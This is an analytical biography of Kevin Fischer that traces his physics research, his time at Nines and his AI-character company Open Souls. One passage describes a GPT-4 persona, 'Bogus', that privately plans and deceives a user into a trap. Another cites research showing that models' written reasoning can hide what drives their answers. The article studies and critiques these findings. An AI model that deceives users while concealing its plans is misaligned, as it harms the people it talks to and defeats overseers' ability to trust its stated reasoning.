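# Kevin Fischer, founder of Open Souls: career and work

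## From quantum physics and radiology to AI characters

Kevin Fischer, a physicist by training, worked in quantum optics and then in machine learning for radiology. He later founded Open Souls, which set out to build AI characters with what he called souls. A few months before he announced the company, *Reflective Linguistic Programming (RLP)* (Fischer, 2023) described a way to make such characters write out their own feelings and plans around each reply.

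Language models come up throughout Fischer's work with AI. A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word. It writes whole sentences by repeating the prediction, adding each new word to the text so far. Given one side of a conversation, it writes the other. Fischer's 2023 paper used OpenAI's GPT-4, which works this way. He called such models tools for predicting the next word, with no desires or experience behind the text.

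A prompt is the written instructions and context that a model receives before it answers. One of Fischer's prompts is, in full, "You are an evil entity called Bogus that eats children". The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so the character disappears when the sentence is removed. In fine-tuning, a developer changes the model by training it further on a chosen set of examples, such as one person's messages. This adjusts the numbers inside the program until its predictions of the next word are closer to that person's habits.

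Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In the paper, Fischer describes it slightly differently, as machines that can "emulate human cognition". He cared about what a machine was like to talk to, and a program might do a chemist's work well without resembling a chemist in conversation.

### Physics at Stanford

The plainest statement of Fischer's education comes from a podcast. Introducing an episode of his show Wunderdog, Runde (2024), in *Kevin Fischer, founder and CEO of OpenSouls*, called his guest a quantum physics PhD turned AI chief executive, and gave neither a university nor a year. (Most of the episode notes are a machine-written summary, which wrongly makes Open Souls a part of OpenAI. The line about the PhD is in the host's own introduction and deserves more trust.)

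The founder of Open Souls is very probably the Kevin A. Fischer who published physics papers for years with Jelena Vučković, head of the Nanoscale and Quantum Photonics Lab in Stanford's Ginzton Laboratory, according to Stanford's *Jelena Vuckovic* page. The name and field match, and the founder's Twitter handle, @KevinAFischer, includes the physicist's middle initial. The handle appears in the announcement reposted on Bmann Consulting's *Open Souls* page. But no thesis record, profile or statement by Fischer linking the two has turned up. The founder's Stanford doctorate is therefore an inference, though a good one, and the physics work described below is his only if that inference is correct.

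Rankless' *Kevin A. Fischer*, an automatically compiled profile, lists 43 papers and about 1,400 citations. It classes 19 of the papers as artificial intelligence, but they are almost certainly not early work toward his later career. The profile also lists exactly 19 papers under quantum information and cryptography, probably because the underlying database files that topic under AI.

One line of this research concerns light sources that emit photons, the smallest units of light, one at a time. Some schemes for quantum cryptography and quantum computing need pulses with a known number of photons, which an ordinary laser cannot supply because the number varies randomly from pulse to pulse. *Nonclassical Light Generation from III-V and Group-IV Solid-State Cavity Quantum Systems* (Radulaski, Fischer and Vučković, 2017) reviews one remedy, photon blockade, in which one photon inside a cavity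 keeps a second from entering.

The cavity is a tiny structure in a semiconductor that traps light of one frequency, ω. On its own it would be no help. Its energy levels are evenly spaced (ω, 2ω, 3ω and so on, in units where frequency stands for energy), so a laser tuned to put in one photon will just as happily put in five. The trick is to place a quantum dot inside, a speck of a different semiconductor that behaves like an artificial atom with two energy levels. When the dot and the trapped light exchange energy fast enough, neither has its own levels any more. They share a joint set, and with the two tuned to the same frequency the levels lie at

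nω ± g√n,

where n is the number of energy quanta in the system and g is the strength of the coupling between dot and light.

When the laser is tuned to the upper of the two first levels, at ω + g, one photon enters. Because of the square root, the corresponding second level lies at 2ω + 1.41g, so the next photon would need an energy of ω + 0.41g. The laser's photons each carry ω + g, about 0.59g too much, so the second photon stays out until the first has leaked away.

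That is the ideal case. Real cavities leak quickly, which broadens the energy levels. For typical solid-state devices, Radulaski and colleagues put the leak rate at about three quarters of g, comparable to the mismatch meant to keep the second photon out. The blockade is therefore partial, and much of the chapter deals with complications, including what happens when dot and cavity are tuned apart, how long the laser pulse should last, how vibrations in the crystal interfere, and what to do about dots that blink.

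Another problem with quantum dots is that they form by themselves as the crystal grows, so no two are quite alike. They also need cooling to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The chapter's own proposal was to put several "colour centres" in one cavity. These are point defects in diamond or silicon carbide that come out nearly identical, and a group of them has more energy levels that can be used to block photons. The chapter modelled this device, which nobody had yet built. Radulaski and Fischer share equal credit for the chapter, so it is unclear which ideas were his.

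Fischer was first author on a second strand of research. In *Scattering into one-dimensional waveguides from a coherently-driven quantum-optical system*, he, Trivedi and colleagues worked out how to calculate the light that comes off a small quantum system when a laser pulse hits it. Some of the standard equations diverge where the system meets the waveguide, the channel that carries the light away. They avoided this by dividing time into coarse steps, following the photons step by step, then shrinking the steps to recover continuous time. The method suits cases where few photons come out, which are the cases that matter for single-photon sources.

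Fischer presented the work at the American Physical Society's March Meeting in 2018. The talk's abstract, *Scattering of Coherent Pulses from Quantum-Optical Systems*, by Fischer, Trivedi and colleagues, lists two worked examples: an exact formula for short pulses hitting a two-level system, and a numerical solution for sources that make photons in pairs. Bartlett's *QuTiP Lecture* turned the treatment into a tutorial for QuTiP, an open-source toolbox for simulating quantum systems.

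All this is theory, done with equations and a computer, and it fits the way the founder of Open Souls later talked about his old trade. One of the quotations in Runde's notes has it that in theoretical physics "what matters are your thoughts", along with whatever the subconscious is doing in the background. (The notes don't mark who is speaking, but it can hardly be the host, who admits that the quantum physics was beyond him.)

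It is unclear when Fischer left physics. *Few-particle scattering from localized quantum systems in spatially structured bosonic baths*, by Trivedi, Fischer and colleagues, still listed his address as Stanford in April 2022. This is weak evidence of where he was then, since theoretical papers can take years to appear and authors often keep the address of the place where they did the work.

### Nines

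Fischer next worked on machine learning for medical images at Nines, a company in Palo Alto. The company is well documented, but little is recorded about his role, and no document found so far gives his title, projects or dates there.

Nines publicly introduced itself in November 2019 as a combination of Nines Radiology, a medical practice whose doctors interpreted scans for hospitals, and Nines Labs, a team of engineers and data scientists building software for radiologists. A machine-learning specialist would presumably have worked in Nines Labs. Co-founder David Stavens had previously helped start the online-course company Udacity and Stanford's self-driving car team, according to the launch announcement on the website of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group and early partner.

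The company brought two products through the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software. The first, NinesAI, helped radiologists get to urgent head scans sooner. A scan that shows bleeding in the brain may arrive behind a dozen routine ones, and a delay of minutes can matter. NinesAI analysed each head CT scan as it reached the hospital's image archive and flagged patients whose scans showed signs of an emergency. According to the statement of intended use reproduced by Innolitics, it ran alongside the normal workflow and was not meant to diagnose patients. Ridley (2022), in *AI market churn continues as Sirona buys AI assets from Nines*, names the two conditions it looked for: bleeding inside the skull, and "mass effect", where something such as a tumour or a swelling pushes the brain out of place. The FDA cleared NinesAI in April 2020.

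The second product, NinesMeasure, measured the size of lung nodules, small growths that doctors track because a growing one may be cancer. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* dates the application to 30 September 2020 and the decision to 25 February 2021 (Ridley gives March). The FDA found the tool "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which is a lower standard than proof that patients do better.

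On 18 February 2022, Sirona Medical, a radiology software company in San Francisco, announced that it had bought both products from Nines, along with the data pipeline and machine-learning systems behind them (Sirona Medical, 2022). Olsen reported in *Radiology startup Sirona Medical acquires Nines' AI, some staff* that the deal did not include the medical practice. Some employees moved to Sirona. The sale may have pushed Fischer towards something new, and the timing would fit, but this is a guess because it is unknown whether he was still at Nines by then.

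### A model of himself

His work on AI characters seems to have begun later that year. In his September 2023 post announcing Open Souls, preserved by Bmann Consulting, Fischer wrote that many people had called him crazy "over the last year", which suggests he had started by about autumn 2022. By May 2023 he was using an Open Souls email address on his paper.

The most direct explanation for Fischer's change of career is in the notes to Runde's interview: "The thing about computers is that they're these cold, emotionless objects", and he wanted to make them feel warm. In the machine-written part of the notes, he goes further, suggesting that some additional field may give rise to subjective experience and describing AI souls as a new species of life. If that summary is accurate, he meant the word "soul" somewhat literally, not just as marketing. But the interview dates from May 2024, well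 after he changed careers, and founders tend to make their motives sound neater in retrospect.

Fischer also reportedly trained a language model on his own text messages and had friends talk to it, and said afterwards that he felt he had given its replies himself. No dated account in his own words has turned up, on his Substack newsletter Methexis or anywhere else, and neither has a reliable record of what the friends said, which model he used, or how many messages and friends were involved.

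One person with a laptop and some patience could use the technique. In April 2023, Willison described a similar project by Izzy Miller in *Replacing my best friends with an LLM trained on 500,000 group chat*. Miller had a seven-year group chat with five friends from college. He pulled the messages out of the database on a Mac, turned them into training examples, and fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model from Meta, with code that a Stanford project had published. The resulting model could continue the group's conversation without its members.

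Such a test establishes little in Fischer's case. It was informal, and he was reporting on a model he had built himself. Fine-tuning on a person's messages trains a model to sound like that person, so his sense of recognition is about what one would expect from a copy of his phrasing. Finding out whether the model captured anything more would require friends to judge replies without knowing which came from the model and which from Fischer, and a comparison with a model given only a good prompt. There is no sign that he tried either.

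The experiment also conflicts with Fischer's own later position. In the 2023 paper he argued that no amount of fine-tuning could give a language model what it lacked as a conversation partner, because the words people exchange do not reveal the states of mind that produced them. A file of text messages contains only those words. The experiment probably came before the paper, though this is undocumented. If it did, he had given up on its method by May 2023. The characters he was building by then, including the demon Bogus, relied on prompts.

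## The AI characters and paper of 2023

A one-line prompt gave a character a manner of speaking but no thoughts or plans of its own. To fix this, Fischer had the model write down its thoughts, then fed them back to it at the next turn. He described the idea in an interview with aj_asver, *How AI Chatbots work*. The episode is undated, but the host says Google announced its Bard chatbot "last week", which puts the recording in February 2023.

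Fischer was then running a startup with a co-founder he doesn't name. The company, apparently called Methexis like his newsletter, was testing an app called Solstice, which the host estimated had more than a thousand users. Users typed in who they wanted to talk to and where that person was, and the app played that person. The host, for example, had tried a musical genius stuck on his next record. Fischer thought the setting mattered because a character that exists only inside text messages "will never feel real".

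The other ingredient was memory. He told aj_asver that what we call ego comes from "a consistent record of our prior thoughts being fed back into each other", and that a language model with such a record would develop something similar. He thought he had already seen signs of this when his digital copy, talking with him and his co-founder, became confused about which of them was Kevin Fischer and said that one of them had to be "terminated". This is weak evidence of an ego, because language models learn from plenty of stories in which a clone meets its original and roughly the same thing happens.

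Asked whether the Solstice characters were sentient, Fischer said he didn't believe so, though he sometimes forgot he was talking to a machine. He used "soul" to mean the qualities people sense in one another, and often in cats and dogs. A year later he reportedly made a bolder claim, speaking of a new species of life.

### SocialAGI, Samantha and EmoBot

SocialAGI was both Fischer's open-source JavaScript library for building such characters and a community of developers on the chat service Discord. The developers called the characters "digital souls" on the project's GitHub page, in a copy from August 2023, and said they differed from ordinary chatbots in having "personality, drive, ego, and will". They imagined people turning to the characters as friends, mentors and guardian angels. Their list of remaining work included a coherent theory of mind for the characters and ways to test and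 debug them.

Fischer published the software himself on npm, a registry of shared JavaScript code. His account lists eight packages, including the main library, a tool for hosting a character on a server, and a memory package later marked as deprecated.

The best-known character was Samantha, who came with the library as an example. The sample code greets her, then prints what she "says" and what she "thinks" as separate streams of text. In the hosted version, users could reportedly watch her thoughts appear as she replied. Samantha ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model than GPT-4. Fischer wrote that people reported that she made them feel "heard" in the same way a human would, but he didn't say how many people or how he had asked them.

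Samantha reportedly drew hundreds of users a day until OpenAI changed the underlying model and she turned moody and aggressive. Fischer also reportedly had the idea of a death ceremony, presumably for characters lost to such changes. No dated account of either has turned up, nor has Fischer's own explanation of what went wrong. A likely cause is the model change itself, since Samantha consisted of instructions sent to OpenAI's model, and the same instructions can produce a different temperament in a different model.

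EmoBot, another of his characters, was reportedly a moody teenager that grew tired of talking to him. It is just as thinly documented, but the behaviour matches what Fischer told aj_asver he wanted. His first example of a quality he had tried to give his AI souls was the ability to stop responding. He thought a character that had had enough should be free to take a break or "unfriend you". Fischer saw this as a sign that the character had some will of its own, whereas most companies would treat it as a fault. However, a model can also behave this way simply because its prompt describes a bored teenager.

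### The Degeneracy Problem

Fischer set out the theory behind these characters in May 2023, in the paper on Reflective Linguistic Programming (RLP). It starts from a common complaint that chatbots' conversation is nearly human yet feels as if nobody is there. He traces this to what he calls the Degeneracy Problem, in which different states of mind share the same words. The name probably comes from physics, where an energy level is "degenerate" if several quantum states share it.

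He defines the following quantities for a speaker at time t:

- S(t) is the speaker's mental state, including beliefs, desires and intentions.
- B(t) is what the speaker believes about the listener's mental state. It can be wrong.
- T_s and T_b are the targets. T_s is the mental state the speaker wants to be in, and T_b is what the speaker would like to be able to believe about the listener's.
- U(t) is the utterance, the only part that anyone else can observe.

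A function h, the speaker's strategy for choosing words, connects them:

U(t) = h(S(t), B(t), T_s, T_b)

The Degeneracy Problem is that h is many-to-one. Fischer states this as a conjecture: for every utterance U(t) there are two different mental states, S₁ and S₂, and two different beliefs about the listener, B₁ and B₂, such that

h(S₁(t), B₁(t), T_s, T_b) = h(S₂(t), B₂(t), T_s, T_b) = U(t).

Suppose a friend asks how you are and you text back "I'm fine". You might be tired and think the question was just polite, or hurt and think your friend is prying. In both cases you send the same words with the same goal, to be left alone.

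Fischer dismisses fine-tuning because, he argues, a model that cannot infer the states behind the words cannot keep those states consistent as the conversation goes on. He also rules out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

### Seven steps and a demon

RLP is meant to supply what the words of a conversation leave out. For each message, the model completes a fixed series of sentences, only one of which contains the reply meant for the user. The rest stay in the record for the next turn.

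Fischer divides the process into seven steps. He demonstrates it with Bogus, a demon inspired by *Hansel and Gretel*, using GPT-4 as the model. The table shows each step's purpose and its contents when the user opens with "hi".

| Step | Purpose | Bogus, after "hi" |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | The developer sets the personality, which is the starting state S(0) | "an evil entity called Bogus that eats children" |
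| Introspection | React to the message and update S | Feels "excited" |
| Recall | Bring back the previous plan | "to search for my next victim" |
| Deliberation | Consider the message and choose the targets T_s and T_b | "this human might be a good target" |
| Message formation | Produce the utterance U | "Hello, little one. What brings you here?" |
| Retrospection | Judge the message and update B, the belief about the user | "I should have come up with a better plan" |
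| Planning | Decide what to do next | "gain their trust and then fulfill my evil desires" |

Two of these lines are odd. Bogus recalls a previous plan, but this is the first message, so there was none. The model made one up because the template has a slot for it. In the retrospection, Bogus regrets the greeting. Fischer says this step looks at the message's effect on the listener, but the model apparently writes all the lines at once, before the user can respond.

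The later turns work better. Bogus suggests a game called "Dark Whispers" that requires a secluded place. The user says it sounds dangerous, and Bogus offers reassurance. When the user answers "Ummmm", Bogus drops the game and asks what the user does for fun. The user likes babies, which Bogus privately identifies as material for a new plan. The demon proposes that they volunteer together to look after some, in a place that is secluded "for the safety of the babies". The user agrees, arrives, and learns that it was a trap.

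The user sends twelve messages in the conversation. From the second onwards, the "previous plan" in Bogus's notes repeats the "next plan" from the turn before, word for word. This repetition is RLP's whole memory, and it works for all twelve turns. Because the plan is in the text given to the model, the model doesn't have to infer what the demon intends from the friendly dialogue.

Fischer chose deception because psychologists treat it as a marker of "theory of mind", the ability to understand that other people have their own beliefs. A child who lies has to know that somebody else can believe something false. Lying is much weaker evidence of this ability in a language model, which has learned from an enormous number of stories about liars, including ones like *Hansel and Gretel*, where a witch lures children with something they like.

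His formal definition of deception has a problem too. An honest utterance depends on all four quantities, but for a deceptive one he writes

U(t) = h(T_s, T_b),

where at least one target differs from the speaker's true state or belief. The deceiver's words then depend only on the impression they are meant to create. But Fischer also says, plausibly, that a deceiver has to understand the listener's current state of mind, and that is B(t), which the formula has just dropped. Bogus changes tactics when the user hesitates, so the demonstration fits the prose better than the equation.

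### What the demonstration can support

The paper's evidence is one persona and sample transcripts, with no measurements. For comparison, Fischer shows a short chat with Bogus running on GPT-4 with only the one-line prompt. He says this version has no agenda, answers questions, and soon ends the conversation when the user gives it nothing to work with. He doesn't say how many conversations he tried, how he chose the ones he printed, or who typed the user's side. The user seems to have been playing along, since the last message, after the trap has closed, is "ACKCKCKCKCKCKCK".

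The two versions of Bogus also differed in more than one way. Both had the same personality, but one also had a template that required feelings and a plan at every turn. The difference in their behavior could come from the running notes, as Fischer believes, or simply from telling the model to have a plan. To find out which, he would have needed a third version with a prompt such as "pursue a secret goal over the whole conversation" but no written notes. He would also have needed many conversations with each version, and judges who didn't know which was which.

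Fischer claimed that the behaviour was neither programmed nor prompted. As far as the transcripts show, he is right about the lying, since no instruction tells Bogus to deceive anyone. But the planning was prompted, because every turn ends with "My next plan is" and the model has to finish the sentence. Bogus is a demon that eats children and is talking to a possible victim, so few of the plans that fit the character would be honest.

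### Does the argument hold?

Fischer offers no proof of his conjecture, but it is easy to believe. People have far more shades of feeling and belief than things to say, so many different states must produce the same words. It is harder to see how his conclusion about language models follows from it.

Words underdetermine mental states, but this does not show that a language model can't keep a character consistent, because the character has no original mind to recover. The model is in much the same position as a writer who takes over a serial novel after its author dies without leaving notes. If the published chapters don't settle whether an uncle is a murderer, the new writer can't recover what the author intended, but only needs to choose one version of the uncle that fits those chapters and stick to it. Each new line of a conversation also adds constraints, so a long conversation leaves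 less room for error than a single "I'm fine".

Fischer's point is partly right. The new writer remembers having decided that the uncle did it, while a model that keeps no notes may have to work out who did it again at every turn, from the dialogue alone, and its answer could drift. Written notes are a sensible remedy. Fischer presented this drift as a fundamental limit, but his argument doesn't establish that. It is a practical weakness, which might be large or small, and better training might reduce it.

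His claim that no amount of fine-tuning or RLHF could help has held up poorly. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first of many models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. In *conversation with chatgpto1 september 2024* (2024), a transcript from that month, the model displays notes under headings such as "Weighing potential responses" before replying to a user who has been discussing an empty mind. This is similar to Fischer's deliberation step but doesn't use his template. The notes can even sound like one of his characters. In December 2025 Willison quoted the reasoning Google's Gemini produced as it processed another model's comments on its code, which begins "Oh, so we're seeing other people now?" and ends with a resolution to "crush this".

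Fischer could reasonably reply that these models do better because they write down something that ordinary dialogue leaves out, which was his idea all along. He had already presented RLP as a relative of chain-of-thought prompting, where a user asks a model to show its working. He could add that the training mostly rewards correct answers to problems in fields like mathematics and programming, so it isn't quite the RLHF he named and wasn't designed to keep a model that is playing a demon in character. Still, he was wrong to suppose that private notes had to come from a prompt, because developers can train a model to write them.

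Such notes may not show what drives a model's output. In a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

The same doubt applies to Bogus. The template required the sentence "This last message made me feel excited", and it doesn't necessarily describe anything inside GPT-4. The sentence could still affect what the model writes next, as the copied plans suggest. Fischer could have tested this by secretly replacing one of the demon's plans with a kind one and checking whether the next message changed.

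### Limits and ethics

Fischer acknowledges that RLP has no long-term memory beyond its running notes, so details can drop out as a conversation grows longer. He also acknowledges that it needs GPT-4 or a similarly strong model, because the open-source models of the time couldn't follow such intricate instructions. Samantha already ran on the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, but with an adapted version of the method. He suggested that splitting the template into several prompts might make it work on weaker models.

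SocialAGI later split the process up in this way. In the paper's appendix, a developer creates Bogus by giving a name and a one-line "essence", then choosing GPT-4 and RLP from a list of options. In *Subroutines for AI Souls*, the documentation for a later version of SocialAGI, developers instead build a character's thinking one step at a time, with a separate request to the model for each step. They can also connect models from outside OpenAI. Another copy of the SocialAGI instructions gives the example of Elizabar, a grumpy medieval merchant trying to sell a rusty sword. The first request produces his feelings about a customer, the second his thoughts on how to make the sale, and the third what he says aloud. Developers choose the steps and their order, so a character no longer has to reflect on its greeting before anyone has answered.

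According to the paper's ethics statement, RLP could produce AI personalities that advocate harmful behaviour. Fischer nevertheless argues that developers need this ability for safety. He says that checking a chatbot's output for explicitly harmful content is not enough, because the same character, such as an imitation of a dead relative, may comfort one person and distress another. He proposes testing chatbots before release on simulated users, including some who are mentally unstable or inclined to harm themselves. Later systems might predict a real user's reactions several steps ahead and steer the conversation accordingly.

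The testing proposal is sensible as far as it goes, but it assumes that simulated users would behave like real people in distress, and the paper doesn't show that they would. Steering is more troubling, because a program that models a user's state of mind, predicts the next reaction and adjusts its words to get a particular result is doing what Bogus did with the babies. Fischer's version has a kinder purpose, but he doesn't discuss who would choose that purpose or whether the user would know.

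Fischer called for "stringent safety measures" around hostile characters, but also warned that sterilising AI to make it uniformly safe would lead to its own dystopia. Developers who downloaded the library had to supply those measures themselves. The GitHub page for SocialAGI gives a similar warning about recreating a dead grandparent. It says that tools to reduce such risks are planned, but that "we do not currently offer any solutions".

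## Open Souls: the company, its software and its fate

In July 2023 an article quoted Fischer as saying that AI souls were "100% the solution to the alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems act in line with human interests and values. AI companies were mostly training their models to be polite and helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Fischer saw a risk in this because he thought an AI that hides its negative thoughts is dangerous.

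The worry makes sense because training a model to sound cheerful could remove the warning signs and leave the cause in place. Similarly, a boss learns about grievances from employees' complaints, and if the company punishes every complaint, employees will stop complaining but may still have the same grievances. Fischer's demon Bogus wrote out its plot in plain English, so a developer reading the notes could have ended the conversation before anyone reached the babies.

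But the user saw only the friendly messages. Bogus was the kind of AI that Fischer warned about, and his method helped it stick to its plan. Readable thoughts make a system safer only if somebody reads them and they reflect what drives its behaviour. Chen and colleagues' later experiments with hints give reason to doubt that the thoughts do reflect this.

The article included an obvious objection to Fischer's claim, that humans themselves commit atrocities. The objection is strong because war criminals have personality, drive, ego and will, as nurses do. Giving a machine these qualities doesn't determine how it will use them. Fischer would also have needed a reliable way to produce good souls, but his software was deliberately neutral on this. The GitHub page for SocialAGI, his earlier library, mentioned a hope for "pro-social" AI but advertised tools that could model "nearly any cognitive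 mind". It also required developers to cover the project's legal costs if their characters caused trouble.

A more modest claim is easier to defend, which is that an AI with a humanlike mind might at least be dangerous in familiar ways, because people have long practice at noticing when somebody is angry, jealous or scheming. But a human with a grudge can't make a thousand copies of himself, and much of what restrains people depends on such limits.

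Fischer also suggested that real and simulated feeling may not differ in practice. He made a similar point about friendship in the Wunderdog interview. The episode's page on Poddtoppen, a podcast directory, quotes him as doubting that it matters whether "our profound connection happens with a digital or a physical intelligence". The host found this off-putting at first.

He has a point about the user's experience, since a character that sulks is just as hard to talk to whether or not it feels anything. But whether it feels anything could matter a great deal for alignment. Guilt restrains people partly because it is unpleasant, and a model that writes "I feel guilty" may have nothing unpleasant to avoid.

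### Betaworks and the launch

On 28 June 2023 Open Souls began a three-month programme for twelve start-ups at Betaworks, a New York investment firm that had backed Hugging Face, now a well-known host for AI models. Betaworks' *AI Camp* lists Fischer as the only founder of Open Souls, though in February he had spoken of a co-founder. It is unclear whether that person had left or didn't count as a founder of the new company.

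Open Souls was a slightly odd choice for Betaworks' AI camp. In the call for applicants, *Apply to Betaworks' Summer '23 AI Camp*, Borthwick (2023) asked for products that "superpower humans, rather than replace them", and described copying human thought and action as "a large but finite opportunity". Fischer wanted to build artificial people. The programme's description of his company avoids this conflict by leaving out any mention of a new species of life and concentrating on practice: developers could use the software to simulate closing a sale or having a difficult conversation with an employee.

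The programme offered each company $500,000. According to the terms published by Betaworks, half came from Betaworks and half from Greycroft, Differential VC and Mozilla Ventures. They invested through a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", under which investors pay now and receive shares when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. The investors would get a 25% discount, so if new investors paid $1 a share, the $500,000 would buy about 667,000 shares at 75 cents each. Betaworks also took 5% of the company's common stock.

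Open Souls very probably received this money, though no document confirms it. Betaworks could have changed the terms, since it had planned for eight to ten companies and ended up with twelve. Its programme page gives the amount raised by several of the others, including exactly $500,000 for Deftly, but no figure for Open Souls. No later investment has turned up. An unsigned testimonial on Betaworks' *Camp* page, presumably by Fischer, credits the firm with the existence of Open Souls because it "took a real chance on me when no-one else would". This suggests that other investors had turned him down.

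He presented the company publicly that September at Betaworks, where two of his characters performed what he called a mock Zoom firing call live on stage, one presumably dismissing the other. This was probably at the programme's Demo Day on 20 September, since Fischer's announcement later that month places the performance "last week". The schedule in Betaworks' *AI Camp* (2023) allots twelve companies a total of 110 minutes, or about nine minutes each.

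In the post preserved by Bmann Consulting, Fischer wrote that few people in the room were believers before he spoke, and that by the end everyone was certain they had witnessed "a historic moment in humanity's relationship with machines". No account from anyone in the audience has been found to compare with his.

The demonstration also did not test the hard part of the product, which is responding to a person, because two language models give each other clean, complete sentences. A manager practising a dismissal will mumble, lose the thread and say things no script allows for. Even a gripping scene would have given a customer little evidence of how well the software would handle that.

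It does make a good test of Fischer's view about feelings. The manager only needs the character to react as a hurt person would. But if the character can be hurt, a manager who rehearses twenty times has put it through twenty dismissals. Fischer's "in practice" covers what the manager needs. Because he hoped to create a new species, he would also need to address the possible harm to the character, and he doesn't seem to have done so.

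Fischer's announcement used the handle @OpenSoulsPBC, and the accompanying video had "Open Souls PBC" in its title. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, an American for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The label fits Fischer's talk of a mission, but neither the post nor the video's title includes a state of registration or the public benefit, so the company's legal status remains unconfirmed.

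### Who else built it

Fischer didn't write the software alone. A second account on npm, the registry where he published his code, also carries the SocialAGI and Soul Engine packages. Its older packages are mostly tools for the blockchain projects Ethereum and Tupelo. A copy of SocialAGI is also on GitHub under the name of Quorum Control, the company that developed Tupelo. These links suggest that an engineer came to Open Souls from Quorum Control, but the npm account gives no real name and the GitHub copy lists no contributors.

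Around July 2024, the Open Souls GitHub page showed twelve repositories and no public members. One repository was a Discord bot for EmoBot, which confirms that the moody teenager character existed.

### How the Soul Engine worked

In an interview with Accelerometer, Fischer reportedly called his work "cognitive engineering". The phrase suits the Soul Engine, the company's main product, better than it suits his earlier characters. The engine kept the separate thinking steps of SocialAGI and let a developer decide when a character's whole manner should change.

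The company's own example is a character that plays twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. ClawSouls, a competitor that has written about the engine, lists three stages for a guessing character: introduction, guessing and frustrated. The questions and thoughts below are invented to show how the parts fit together.

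The first part is working memory, the record of everything the character has heard, thought and said. A working memory can't be altered once it is made. When the user says "It's alive", the program leaves the existing memory unchanged and makes a new one with that line at the end. This helps developers trace mistakes. If the character suddenly asks whether the animal runs on petrol, the developer can go back through the memories one at a time and find the thought where it went wrong.

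The second part is the cognitive step, a single request to the model like those in SocialAGI. It takes the current memory and returns two things:

f(M) = (M′, v)

Here M is the old memory, M′ is the new one with the result added, and v is the result itself, in a form that ordinary code can use. A single turn of the game might go like this:

1. The user answers "Yes, it's bigger than a dog", and the program adds the line to memory.
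2. A first step has the model think privately: "Alive and bigger than a dog. It could be a horse."
3. A second step, which can now draw on that thought, produces the spoken question: "Do people ride it?"
4. After the user replies, a third step asks whether the character has found the answer, and allows only "yes" or "no".

The restriction in the last step matters because without it a language model might reply "Ooh, getting warmer!", which a program can't use to decide what to do next. The earlier library, SocialAGI, already had a function for such decisions. Its documentation gives the example "Should Bogus ramble or stop talking?" Open Souls' *Working Memory for AI Souls* presents the later design as a way to make a character's thinking more predictable, because each step changes the memory in one distinct way.

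The third part, the mental process, is a mode of behaviour with its own instructions, and it determines which steps run. The character is always in one of these modes. In the introduction mode, the guesser says hello and explains the rules. Once the user is ready, the code moves it to the guessing mode, where it runs the steps above. After, say, ten wrong guesses, the code moves it to the frustrated mode, where it responds to a "no" with a complaint instead of a thoughtful question.

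A developer could try to get the same behavior from one long prompt telling the model to play twenty questions and become frustrated after ten wrong guesses. But the model would then have to keep count, which ordinary code does more reliably than language models of that period did. The version with separate steps is slower and more expensive, because it makes three requests a turn, or sixty over twenty turns, compared with twenty for the single prompt. No test has turned up comparing how the two feel to play against.

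The guesser's bad temper comes from its instructions, as may have been the case with EmoBot, and here a programmer also chose when it would show. This makes the character easier to control, which is good for safety, but it fits poorly with the aim of giving the character a will of its own.

The engine added several features that Fischer's 2023 method lacked. According to SourcePulse's *opensouls*, a tracker's summary of the public code, it saves a character's full state, so a player who leaves at question twelve can return the next day and continue. Slow tasks can run in the background during the conversation. Long-term storage retrieves old material by similarity of meaning, so a remark about "my mare" could come up again when the user mentions horses. This partly addresses the memory problem Fischer admitted in his paper. The character's personality is stored in an ordinary text file, and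 developers see their edits take effect at once.

Open Souls described the whole package as "NextJS + Vercel" for digital minds. Next.js is a free set of tools for building websites, and the company Vercel makes money by hosting those sites. The comparison suggests the same plan for characters, with free tools and a hosted engine. In 2024 the Open Souls community page offered example characters under the permissive MIT licence, but running them required access to the engine, which anybody could get by joining the company's Discord server. There is no known price list or paying customer, so it is unclear whether the hosting earned anything.

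### The company goes quiet

The software was changing fast in mid-2024. Fischer's npm account showed the main Soul Engine package at version 0.1.30 in about May and 0.1.49 by July. A page for Open Souls' client library, which let other programs talk to a character, lists 798 in June, apparently the number of weekly downloads. That is a small audience, and such counts also include automated downloads.

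A ClawSouls post gives the most detailed account of the decline. It reports that the company's website is down, most of its GitHub repositories are deleted or private, and the company had published nothing on npm for over a year. ClawSouls found no shutdown announcement, "just silence". The post is undated, but it mentions OpenClaw, an AI agent project that took that name in early 2026. If the rest of the post is right, the last npm release came between July 2024 and the end of 2025.

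ClawSouls also reports that the documentation is offline, but it checked docs.opensouls.com. The company's own packages sent developers to docs.souls.chat, so a dead page at docs.opensouls.com is only weak evidence that the documentation is offline.

ClawSouls has its own standard for describing AI characters, and its post ends by recommending it. Its four reasons for the failure are therefore an interested party's guesses, and it concedes that nobody can know for certain:

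- **The engine tied developers to particular tools.** ClawSouls says it worked only with Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. The public version does require Bun, but the company's 2024 instructions used the standard npm tools, and ClawSouls' own comparison table lists the engine under Node.js, Bun's older rival.
- **It was too hard to learn for what it added.** A good prompt supposedly got most developers 80% of the way. This is plausible, since the guessing game needs three new concepts before anyone asks a question, but the post gives no source for the figure.
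- **The market moved from characters to agents that carry out tasks.** The timing fits. The same post also says Open Souls "proved the demand exists", which pulls the other way.
- **Developers could go straight to the model companies.** This is the most convincing of the four. Open Souls had to persuade people to put its service between their app and a model they could already use without it.

The post's main lesson is that a personality should be a text file that any software can read. The Soul Engine already kept personalities in text files, but it used code for the character's changes of mood and order of thinking, which a text file can describe but not enforce.

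The engine is still available, although the company has gone silent. Its code is now public, so a developer with an OpenAI key can run it on a home computer without going through Open Souls. The examples include Samantha. Copies of the SourcePulse page from May and November 2026 both list the last change as nine months old, which puts it between about August 2025 and February 2026. The project's notes describe the code as "almost 3 years old", which suggests a date late in that range if they count from the start of SocialAGI in 2023.

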